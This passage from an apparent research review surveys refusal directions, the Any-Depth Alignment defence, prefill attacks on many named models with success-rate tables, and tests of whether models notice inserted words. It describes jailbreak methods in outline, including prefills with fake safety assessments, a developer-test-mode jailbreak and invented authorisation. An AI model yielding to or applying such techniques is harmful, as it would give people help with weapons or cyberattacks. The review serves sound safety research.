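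The jailbreak result does not hold for every attack. *HARC* (2026) confirmed that the two directions are separable but found that jailbreaks can suppress either or both signals before the reply begins. It also found that a model may recognise harmful content while writing it and still not refuse.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) showed that the refusal signal depends strongly on the kind of answer a model is about to give. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons in open-ended and multiple-choice form. For questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form, the similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. In multiple-choice form, the instruction to reply with a letter lowered the similarity to about 0.036, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts, and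 the model almost always answered.

To test the cause, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a token that begins a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. Preparing an answer letter therefore partly suppresses refusal, but most of the suppression remained with the ten heads off, and the effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B. Topic cannot explain the difference between the formats, because both used the same questions. The experiment did not measure a separate harmfulness signal.

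### Making the model reassess its answer

Zhao and colleagues measured the model before its reply, whereas a prefill acts after that point. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could still recognise harm hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer. Their method, Any-Depth Alignment, inserts the assistant header (the template tokens that introduce the model's turn) partway through the reply.

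The simpler version needs no training. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the reply, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model refuses, the software stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the reply continues. In the second version, a linear probe reads the activation at the inserted header and stops the reply if it detects harm, without the model writing any extra tokens.

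The table gives Gemma-2-9B's refusal rates on four sets of requests after a 500-token harmful prefill. It includes a third approach, in which the software asks the model directly whether its previous response was harmful.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Insert header and generate | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
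| Insert header and probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Ask the model | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |

The probe's harm detection rate stayed near 100% in all nine open-weight models at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. Generating after the header worked less well in models with weaker safety training, such as a distilled DeepSeek model, although the probe still detected harm in them. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15% as prefills grew longer. Zhang and colleagues could not read its activations, so they added a second assistant message to imitate the header. The model then refused at least 90% of the time at every depth.

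The header contains no information about harm, and inserting it doesn't change the model's parameters. The model must therefore still have what it needs to refuse, even after thousands of cooperative tokens. In one example from Gemma-2, features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the inserted header.

However, the information available at the header could come from a new assessment rather than one that persisted throughout the reply. The header starts a fresh turn, where safety training has its strongest effect, and from there the model can process both the original request and the harmful text again. Two of Zhang and colleagues' measurements fit a new assessment better. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart at the header as the reply grew longer, which suggests that the harmful text itself supplied much of the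 evidence. Probes were also consistently less accurate at the last token of the reply than at an inserted header, so the information was harder to read where the model was choosing its next word. Testing for persistence requires measurements at the forced words themselves. Yang and colleagues later took these measurements and found that the harmfulness signal weakened but remained detectable.

### From a readable signal to knowledge

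The harmful and harmless texts that researchers use to fit a harm probe may differ in other ways too. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that the harmful instructions in AdvBench, a common test set, all end with a full stop, while the harmless ones in Alpaca, a common comparison set, almost never do. A classifier that uses only final punctuation separates the two almost perfectly. Arditi and colleagues used data from both, but their interventions are some evidence that they found more than a punctuation difference, since a direction that represented only full stops should not control refusal.

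Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation and fitted probes on 12 small models from four families. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the probes ranked the harmful one higher about 98% of the time. They worked almost as well on two collections of harmful requests not used for fitting. They also separated harmful requests from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so alarming vocabulary alone does not explain the result. The probes detected harm essentially as well in abliterated models as in the originals, which supports the view that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. These tests used plainly worded English requests, with no jailbreaks.

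The probes also worked on base models, so a model can carry a readable harm signal without any safety training, and that signal doesn't have to come with a tendency to object. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* uses snapshots from a model's training to give causal evidence that pretraining and safety training are linked. Harm directions from late in pretraining could steer the finished chat model modestly, and directions from later training steered it much more strongly. Safety training seems to build on a distinction the model has already learned and connect it more closely to behaviour.

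Writing style is a particular concern for Any-Depth Alignment because its probe could have learned to recognise one model's style. Zhang and colleagues used a jailbroken GPT model to write both the harmful answers that trained the probe and the prefills that tested it, while the harmless training examples came from other sources. However, the probe also worked when the tested models wrote the harmful text themselves. Across four prompt-based attacks on Gemma-2-9B, it cut the average attack success rate from 76.5% to 2%, and it flagged only 0.4% of XSTest conversations. The method that generates after the header uses no trained probe, so this concern doesn't apply to it.

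Topic is harder to rule out because harmful test requests are largely about weapons, crime and abuse, and a probe might detect those subjects instead of an intention to do harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* likewise found that different kinds of harm have related but distinct directions. We would expect both results if the signal mixes subject matter with a more general judgement. XSTest helps because its prompts resemble harmful ones, but it has only 250 of them.

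Even a probe that passes all these checks may not identify the mechanism the model uses. Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to activations across the words of a request and another to the activation at the end of the prompt, at the same layer. Both detected harm well, but the directions were 73 degrees apart, and deleting the second barely affected detection across the words. He concluded that a probe finds a direction suited to one way of reading the activations, and that identifying the model's mechanism requires causal experiments.

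When Zhao and colleagues steered the model by subtracting the harmfulness direction, it stopped calling a harmful request harmful. This shows that the direction can affect the model's own judgement, not only a probe's output. The direction may still have no such effect while the model is complying with a jailbreak, when it isn't being asked about harm.

The most direct evidence that a model can judge harm while complying comes from asking it. When asked after 500 tokens of a harmful answer that it would otherwise have continued, Gemma-2-9B identified the answer as harmful at least 95% of the time. Without the question, it refused only about 1% of the time. The question also produced false alarms on 20.6% of XSTest prompts, so some of the 95% reflects a tendency to say yes, but the gap between 95% and 1% is far too large for false alarms to explain.

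## 2025 to 2026: how well prefill attacks work on commercial and open-weight models

Customers who use a model through a commercial interface can't read its activations or edit its parameters, but in early 2025 several providers still let them write the start of the model's reply. In April 2025, Li and colleagues measured how much this feature weakened the models' safeguards. They sent 520 harmful requests from AdvBench to each of six widely used models that accepted prefills.

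Li and colleagues tried two kinds of prefill. The fixed kind was the same agreeing phrase for every request. For the optimised kind, a second language model wrote a prefill for each request and read the reply. If a judge model decided the attack had failed, the second model rewrote the prefill and tried again, up to a set number of rounds. The researchers also tested an existing jailbreak, ReNeLLM, which rewords the request and places it in an invented scenario. The table gives the success rates according to the judge model.

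| Model | Fixed prefill | Optimised prefill | Reworded request | Reworded request and optimised prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 99.6% | 81.5% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36.5% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 22.7% | 37.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 12.2% | 63.7% | 85.8% |

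The optimised prefills had several attempts at each request, so part of their advantage over the fixed phrase comes from persistence.

The low rates for Claude are hard to interpret because its replies to optimised prefills often broke off after a few words, and Li and colleagues suspected that a separate filter was stopping them. If so, the rates partly measure the filter rather than the model's own resistance. Prefilling was also much more effective when combined with rewording that disguised the request. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the fixed prefill alone succeeded 12% of the time, rewording alone 38%, and both together 73%. The two may overcome different obstacles, since rewording makes the request look less harmful and the prefill skips the opening refusal.

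### Fifty open-weight models

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published the largest study of prefill attacks up to that point. It covered 50 open-weight models from six developers, including versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 and 4, gpt-oss, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7. The main test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

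For each request, they made five versions of 23 types of prefill, or 115 prefills in total. An abliterated Gemma model wrote the text for 20 of the types after seeing the request and one example, so an attacker would need little skill to do the same. Simple programs produced the other three types by garbling a prefill that agreed to the request, for example by reversing it.

Two judge models scored every reply. One rated from 0 to 5 how much the reply would help someone do harm, and the other gave a yes or no. An attack counted as successful only if the rating was at least 4 and the other judge's answer was yes. Neither judge received the prefill, so any harmful words in it could not count towards the model's score.

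Let $S(r,a,v)$ be 1 if version $v$ of prefill type $a$ succeeded on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ as the set of requests, the study reports two success rates:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_v S(r,a,v), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{a,v} S(r,a,v)$$

The first applies to an attacker who tries five versions of the most effective prefill type on each request. The second applies to one who tries all 115 prefills and needs only one to work.

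These rates are much higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, at least one would succeed about 10% of the time in five attempts and about 90% of the time in 115. Struppek and colleagues therefore also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so for that model a prefill mainly saves the attacker time. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more consistently without a prefill, so their results are better evidence of what prefilling adds.

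With the best single type of prefill, the success rate was 74% on GLM-4.7 and over 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. It was lowest on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, at about 32%. When the attacker could use all 115 prefills, the success rate approached 100% on nearly every model and reached 75% on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next.

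Within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss families, attacks succeeded about as often on larger models as on smaller ones, and in one group of Qwen3 reasoning models they succeeded more often on the larger ones. But the comparison used the any-prefill rate, which is close to 100% for most of these models, so it could hide a difference between sizes. A larger model could be harder to break on each attempt and still fail at least once in 115 attempts. Struppek and colleagues suggested that the Qwen3 exception might come from its mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. The full DeepSeek-R1 and both gpt-oss models also have that design, so this explanation is doubtful.

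### Which prefills work best

The type of prefill mattered more than model size. The table gives average success rates across six recent models, with five versions of each prefill per request.

| Type of prefill | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitates an internal system message or policy | 73.7% |
| Cites an invented scholarly source on the topic | 67.5% |
| Signals the start of a sequence for the model to complete | 67.3% |
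| Agrees and names the request | 47.1% |
| Agrees in general terms | 19.6% |

A generic phrase of agreement, the classic prefill in 2023, now works poorly, although a few forced tokens were often enough to get past Llama-2's refusals. Developers may have trained newer models to recover from familiar openings, which would protect against those phrases without making refusal more robust in general. Less familiar openings do succeed, which fits that explanation, but the study didn't examine how developers trained the models.

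Prefills that mentioned the topic consistently worked better than generic ones. Prefills that garbled the text, by reversing it or filling it with punctuation or emojis, worked worst. These garbled prefills also lowered Qwen3-Next's scores on mathematics problems, so some may have failed because they confused the model rather than because of its safety training.

Individual models were vulnerable to different types of prefill attack. Switching to another language, for example, worked particularly well on gpt-oss and Kimi-K2-Thinking. An average across models can therefore understate the danger to any one of them, because an attacker only has to find one type that works on that model.

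### Prefilling a reasoning model

With reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues mainly placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. On DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, successful attacks usually produced the harmful content inside the reasoning. The model often refused in its final answer, but by then the reasoning already contained organised steps or working code. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which makes sense for open-weight models because their users can read everything the model generates. A service that showed only the final answer would have withheld the harmful content in many of these cases.

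The attacker can also close the reasoning before it begins and prefill the final answer. This worked about as well on DeepSeek-R1 and the original Qwen3 models, and sometimes better, but the answers were often less detailed. Newer Qwen models mostly ignored the marker that ends the reasoning and reasoned anyway.

The placement of the prefill greatly affected how often attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded. When the researchers put prefills in the reasoning, an attacker who could try all 115 succeeded on only 25% of requests. The model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, success rose to at least 99%. The model's ability to refuse therefore depended heavily on reasoning about the request first.

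Skipping the reasoning also made the model less capable. Depending on the prefill, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2%. That loss would matter less to an attacker who only wants facts the model has memorised.

An attacker can avoid most of this loss by tailoring the prefill to the model. Struppek and colleagues noticed that gpt-oss normally begins its reasoning with a short safety assessment, so they prefilled a fake assessment that rated the request as safe. The attack succeeded on 92.2% of requests, and the harmful replies averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general-purpose prefills. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was only 4.8 points below normal.

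The same approach weakened the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. A prefill that imitated the model's own way of reasoning about harm raised the attack's success rate from about 32% to 54.8%, and ending the reasoning right after the prefill raised it to 83.8%. An attacker who studied the model's habits could therefore overcome much of the resistance it showed to general-purpose prefills. Reasoning before answering seems to protect a model only if the model writes the reasoning itself.

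### Prefilling compared with abliteration

Anyone who can prefill an open-weight model can also use an abliterated copy, so prefilling adds to the danger only if it is easier or gives better answers. Struppek and colleagues compared the two on three models. With five attempts per request and no prefill, the abliterated copy of the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests, compared with 91.6% for the non-reasoning version and 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b. These rates are close to what all 115 prefills achieved on the original models.

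GPT-5.2 then compared the best harmful replies from each method for clarity, completeness and depth. It chose the prefilled reply in 86.9% of pairs for gpt-oss-120b, but chose the abliterated model's reply in 92.2% of pairs for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next and 85.8% for the other version. Prefilling had an advantage in this comparison because its best replies were selected from a far larger set. That may have inflated its result on gpt-oss-120b, but the Qwen3-Next results are hard to explain that way. Custom prefills narrowed the gap, with GPT-5.2 choosing the prefilled reply in 28.5% of pairs for the reasoning version.

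Nobody checked whether the harmful instructions in these experiments were correct. Struppek and colleagues expected most of them to be, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. But their requests called for general information, not solutions to specialised technical problems, where a fluent answer is more likely to be wrong. The study is strong evidence that prefills remove refusal from current open-weight models, but weaker evidence about how much a real attacker would gain.

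### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI, the nonprofit research institute behind the February study, has since tested new models soon after their release. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, reported on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that they used through DeepSeek's own interface. The model refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three attacks:

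| Attack | Success | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak that imitates a developer test mode | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| Invented user with special authorisation | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Prefill containing a false safety assessment | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The prefill attack worked almost every time, but it took the longest to prepare and wasn't necessary. The published jailbreak, already shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, worked on the new one without changes. The prefill attack also used the user's message and the system message, so its 99.6% success rate does not measure the effect of the forced words alone. Under attack, the model kept nearly all of its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

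The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It planned to publish the model's parameters by 4 November, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) published FAR.AI's results in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. They asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, first directly and then with a prefill, in which the opening of the answer was already written. The model complied with 0.3% of the direct requests, but with the prefill it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The attack worked in every area they tested.

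They used the same short text every time. In the February study, another model wrote new prefills for each request, and an attacker might need dozens of attempts. Once one person has found a fixed text that works, anyone with a copy can reuse it on any request. The 99.4% figure is the highest rate they found, not an average.

Moonshot had also tried to limit misuse by removing cyberattack material from the training data. In principle, this is a stronger defence than refusal because a prefill can't extract knowledge the model lacks. But the model kept most of its hacking ability. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material left in and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. A prefill that removes the refusal therefore still gives an attacker a model that is better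 at hacking than Kimi K3.

### What providers can block

*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, defines a closed model as one that people can access only through its developer's interface. The developer's servers can require the final assistant message to start empty, and a customer can bypass that check only by finding a flaw in the server.

According to Li and colleagues, Claude, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek models supported prefilling in early 2025, but OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. DeepSeek's interface still accepted prefills in May 2026, and Groq's also supports them. Anthropic has blocked prefilled final turns since Claude 4.6.

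Before then, Anthropic relied on training and on safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a safety report published with the models in May, reports that prefill attacks sometimes worked. Developers could use prefills, but users of the Claude chat app could not. In an internal test, Anthropic found a serious weakness in an early version, and further training reduced it until the model was only slightly more vulnerable than earlier Claude models. The card doesn't give a success rate. In its example, an attacker uses a prefill to make Claude reverse a refusal it has just given and continue with detailed advice on explosives.

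Claude Sonnet 4 was only slightly worse than earlier models at resisting prefill attacks, but the long prefills that Zhang and colleagues tried a few months later usually worked on it.

The card also describes attacks that combine prefills with harmful system prompts. Early versions of Opus 4 would follow a system prompt that told them to shop for drugs, stolen identities or nuclear material. After training, the final version very rarely did so. When it did, the attacker had usually needed to add a long prefill, often one that contained detailed expert knowledge and was repeated on every turn.

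Anthropic argued that these weaknesses did not undermine its protections against the most serious harms, because those protections include safeguards separate from the model. When it repeated its ordinary biology requests with Opus 4's additional safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response. That test didn't use prefills, but a filter that checks finished text should still help against them, because it can reject a harmful answer however the answer began.

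Some evidence suggests that layered safeguards make newer closed models much harder to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests in which FAR.AI automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. An attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area cost $58 to develop, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The tests covered whole systems, including their filters and monitors, and FAR.AI did not report prefill attacks separately. The results therefore cannot show how Claude Fable 5 itself would respond if an attacker could write the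 start of its answer.

Whether users can prefill an OpenAI model depends on who runs it. Customers can't prefill OpenAI's newer hosted models, but anyone can download gpt-oss and prefill it, and Struppek and colleagues found that this attack succeeds almost every time. The check that blocks prefilling is part of the surrounding software, not the parameters, so a person running the model at home can leave it out, along with any output filters. The developer can't fix this later, because people can keep using the version they've already downloaded.

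Even on a hosted model, blocking prefills stops only one kind of attack. An attacker can still ask the model to begin with an agreeing phrase, as Wei and colleagues did in 2023, or write earlier assistant messages in which the model appears to have already complied. In a related attack, many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker supplies a long dialogue full of harmful answers before making the real request. In one of Anthropic's tests of this attack, Claude Opus 4 complied about 25% of the time, almost the same rate as earlier Claude models. Rejecting every prefill in May 2026 would not have protected DeepSeek's model from the published jailbreak, which needed only the user's message.

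## October 2025 to June 2026: whether models notice words they did not write

A prefill attack can succeed whether or not the model notices that someone else wrote the opening of its reply. Noticing matters more in safety testing, where researchers also write words into a model's turn, because a model that recognises the text as foreign may behave differently than if it had written the text itself.

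A forced word is hard to recognise from the text alone, because nothing in the word shows who wrote it. But the model computed a prediction just before the first forced word, and later positions can still read the activations from that computation. If the model gave the forced word a very low probability, the word doesn't match those activations.

As a toy example, suppose that a model gives one-word answers, and that half the time someone replaces the answer with a word drawn at random from a list of 50. If the model would have chosen the word itself with probability $p$, the chance that the word is foreign is

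$$P(\text{foreign} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times p} = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + p}$$

This comes to 99.5% for a word the model would almost never choose ($p = 0.0001$) and 9% for a word it would choose one time in five. A random word is therefore the easiest kind of prefill to catch, while a prefill that closely imitates the model gives almost no sign that it was inserted.

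### Lindsey's test with a single word

In an easy first test for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey gave Claude models a short sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. The user's next message asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

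A model could reach that answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence, work out what it would have said, and conclude that "bread" was an unlikely choice, as anyone with the transcript could. Or it could compare "bread" with its own prediction in the activations it had computed before the word appeared.

To separate these possibilities, Lindsey changed the earlier activations and left the text alone. He first needed a vector for each word $w$. He asked the model to talk about $w$, recorded the activation $h(w)$ just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

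$$v_w = h(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w'} h(w')$$

He then added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at every token of the sentence, which came before the forced word. With the vector for "bread" added, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example the reason was so strange that the model then withdrew it. The injection should have made little difference if the model judged the word only by rereading the text.

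Lindsey repeated the test on 50 random pairs of sentence and word. He used another Claude model to measure how often the replies disowned the word, which he called the apology rate. He plotted this rate for each layer and injection strength but gave no overall figure. For Opus 4.1, the drop in apologies was significant within a range of layers and largest slightly past the middle of the network.

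Two controls make a simpler explanation less likely. Lindsey injected vectors for unrelated words to test whether any disturbance would make the model more willing to accept what it had supposedly said. He also injected the matching vector later, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word. That did not reduce apologies in the same way, so the concept has to be active before the forced word, and activating it only while the model answers isn't enough.

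Lindsey suggested that attention heads might do the checking. An attention head compares a query computed at one position with keys from earlier ones. Here the query could represent the word in the reply, and the key the answer the model had been about to give. Such a check would help a model predict text, and after safety training it could also help the model detect prefills. This is a guess, as the experiment did not identify the heads.

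The result is good evidence that Opus 4.1 uses its earlier activations, but weaker evidence that those activations represent an intention. The injection may have changed how the model interpreted the sentence, making "bread" seem a natural response. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but a model can copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with the wrong things. He described the two explanations as ends of a spectrum, since a model could draw on anything from the raw text to a nearly finished plan for its answer.

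The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and present to some degree in many other Claude models. Lindsey compared the models by the largest drop in apology rate each showed at any layer and strength tested. With 50 trials, an apology rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of many settings would show some drop by chance. Chance may therefore explain the small effects in the other models. It is a less likely explanation for Opus 4.1, where the drop appeared across a range of layers.

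### Replications and objections

Lindsey presented this test as one of several signs that models have some "introspective awareness". He required a model's report about its internal state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state. The influence also had to run inside the network, so a model that inferred its state from its own earlier output would not qualify. The model also had to recognize internally that it was in the state before reporting it, though Lindsey acknowledged that he had not shown this directly. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) points out that people still disagree about what introspection is in humans, and that some philosophers and psychologists consider it an illusion.

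Most of the criticism concerns another experiment in Lindsey's paper, in which he told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Without an injection, none of the publicly available Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. Base models claimed to detect thoughts fairly often when none had been injected, and did no better when one had.

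An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that this bias explained the apparent success of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than Opus 4.1, on yes-or-no questions about injections. Lindsey had tested Opus 4.1 for the same bias by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The injections did not produce more yes answers, so the bias is a weaker objection to the Opus 4.1 results than to the Llama results.

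A model may also detect that something is wrong without being able to identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the detection experiment in large open models. The models could detect an anomaly even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and they then made one up. Some of Lindsey's results look similar. When he injected the negatives of his concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, Opus 4.1 detected them about as often as the originals and named words with no discernible pattern.

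This could help explain why *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports no successes on a very large open model, even after a search over layers and injection strengths. That study used Lindsey's strict criterion, which requires a model to name the concept as well as notice it. A general anomaly detector would not explain the prefill result, though, because that result depended on whether the injected concept matched the forced word.

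A model can also fail to report an injected concept because of how it is prompted, so its denial is poor evidence that the information is missing. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation and then asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model about them, which resembles Lindsey's prefill test more closely. The model almost always denied that anything had happened, reporting only 0.3% of injections, although its internal layers showed signs of detection. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers about which of nine concepts had been injected carried up to 1.66 bits of information, about half of the maximum.

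The hardest objection to rule out is causal bypassing, in which an injection makes a report correct without the report depending on the state it describes. In the prefill test, this would happen if the injected concept made "bread" seem relevant to the sentence without the model checking what it had planned to say. *Introspection or entropy?*, a replication on open models, accepts that injections sometimes cause models to report the injected concept accurately. It questions whether these reports meet Lindsey's stricter conditions, and tests whether the injections merely distort the output.

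*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviewed a year of this work and reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. He also studied how models' descriptions of themselves lead them to deny having mental states, which affects their answers whatever they detect. The most promising models are closed, so outsiders can't test them directly. Shiller argued that researchers with access to these models need to show that they differ from open models, because similar behaviour in open models has more ordinary explanations.

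These objections weaken the general case for introspection more than they weaken the finding about prefills, which has its own controls. But that finding comes from tests of one company's models, using one prompt and forced one-word answers. It doesn't show whether models notice longer and more plausible text.

### Separating detection from resistance

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published a test of that question using only the models' outputs. They separately measured detection and resistance, which earlier work had often treated as one. Detection means that the model says, when asked, that it did not write some of the earlier words attributed to it. Resistance means that its final answer moves away from where the prefill leads, whether or not it mentions the prefill.

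The researchers used low-stakes questions so that objections to harm would not affect either measure. GPT-5 wrote the questions, which were about everyday choices, such as whether mountains are better than beaches. The questions excluded ethics, anything with a correct answer, and politics, where an opinion might seem out of character for any AI assistant. The researchers tested each model only on questions where it made the same choice in all seven wordings. That left 652 of the 1,527 questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 346 and 673 for the other models. Eight models supported prefilling and had enough stable preferences to test. Their scores are not strictly comparable because each model was tested on a different set of questions.

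Wang and colleagues tampered with the model's turn in three ways:

- **Reasoning.** They wrote a few sentences of working that leaned towards one option and stopped mid-sentence. For closed models that don't accept prefilled reasoning, they opened a visible reasoning block in the reply instead.
- **Start of the answer.** They wrote the first 15 to 30 words of the reply, committing to an option and again stopping mid-sentence.
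- **Earlier turn.** They invented a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked the model for its final choice.

Each kind came in two versions, one arguing for the model's usual choice and one arguing against it. In the main experiment, the tested model wrote the inserted text itself, after being told to argue for a particular option. The style was therefore close to its own, which makes the test harder than one using text from another source. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each prefill and predicted which option it favoured, and the researchers dropped the prefills for which it predicted the wrong option.

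After the model had finished, it had to answer immediately, without reasoning, whether all of its earlier words were its own ("me") or someone had inserted some of them ("not me"). GPT-5 judged resistance from the final choice, and a second judge model closely agreed.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the prefill was in the reasoning and argued against its preference. Its balanced detection accuracy was 67.6%, and it resisted 48.6% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of tampered replies that a model flags and the share of untampered replies that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 50%:

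$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate})$$

Opus 4.5 flagged none of the untampered replies, so its accuracy of 67.6% means it flagged about 35% of the tampered ones. Wang and colleagues report detection rates of 9% to 35% across the three kinds of tampering.

The other models also had low false-positive rates, the highest being 7.9% for Gemini 3 Flash on prefilled reasoning. Only Gemini 3 Flash and the three Claude models detected tampering more often than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never flagged the words as not their own.

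A model that never raises a false alarm may need strong evidence before it says "not me", in which case its detection rate understates its ability to recognize words it did not write. The effect of changing the question supports this. In a separate comparison on prefilled reasoning, letting Opus 4.5 think before answering raised its balanced accuracy from 72% to 96%, while a question that explained prefill attacks and listed possible signs of one raised it to 86%. With the strongest prompting, the model detected 95% of these prefills. The same changes raised detection of invented earlier turns from near chance to about 70%. Leaving the words "prefill attack" out of the question lowered accuracy for every kind of tampering.

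However, a model that has time to think, or a list of signs to look for, can examine the transcript as an outside reader would. Its high scores then show that it is good at spotting suspicious text, but they are weak evidence that it consults its earlier activations, as Lindsey proposed.

Detection and resistance often came apart. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other when the prefill opposed its preference.

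| Where the foreign text was | Flagged it but followed it | Moved away without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 often said afterwards that the words weren't its own, yet it had still argued for the option they favoured. Recognising a prefill therefore doesn't guarantee protection from it. When the researchers invented an earlier turn instead, the model mostly neither flagged the text nor returned to its usual preference. When it did return, it seldom said anything was wrong. In this setup it answered in a new turn, so it didn't have to reverse itself mid-sentence.

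Across all models, kinds of tampering and directions, the correlation between balanced detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08, so a model or setting with more of one did not generally have more of the other. This correlation compares averages, and the two could still be related in individual replies. For Opus 4.5's prefilled reasoning, the published rates imply that about 24% of replies showed both detection and resistance, compared with about 17% if the two were independent. They therefore seem somewhat connected within that model.

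### Style, preference and the reasons models give

To find out what drives each measure, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the prefills, keeping the argument and approximate length but changing the phrasing. They then fitted a logistic regression to each outcome:

$$\log \frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 V + \beta_3 DV + \beta_4 M + u$$

The outcome $y$ is 1 if the model detected the prefill (or, in the second regression, resisted it). $D$ is 1 if the prefill opposed the model's preference, $V$ is 1 if another model had reworded it, $M$ is the kind of tampering, and $u$ accounts for some questions being easier than others. Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. For example, an odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a 10% detection rate to about 34%.

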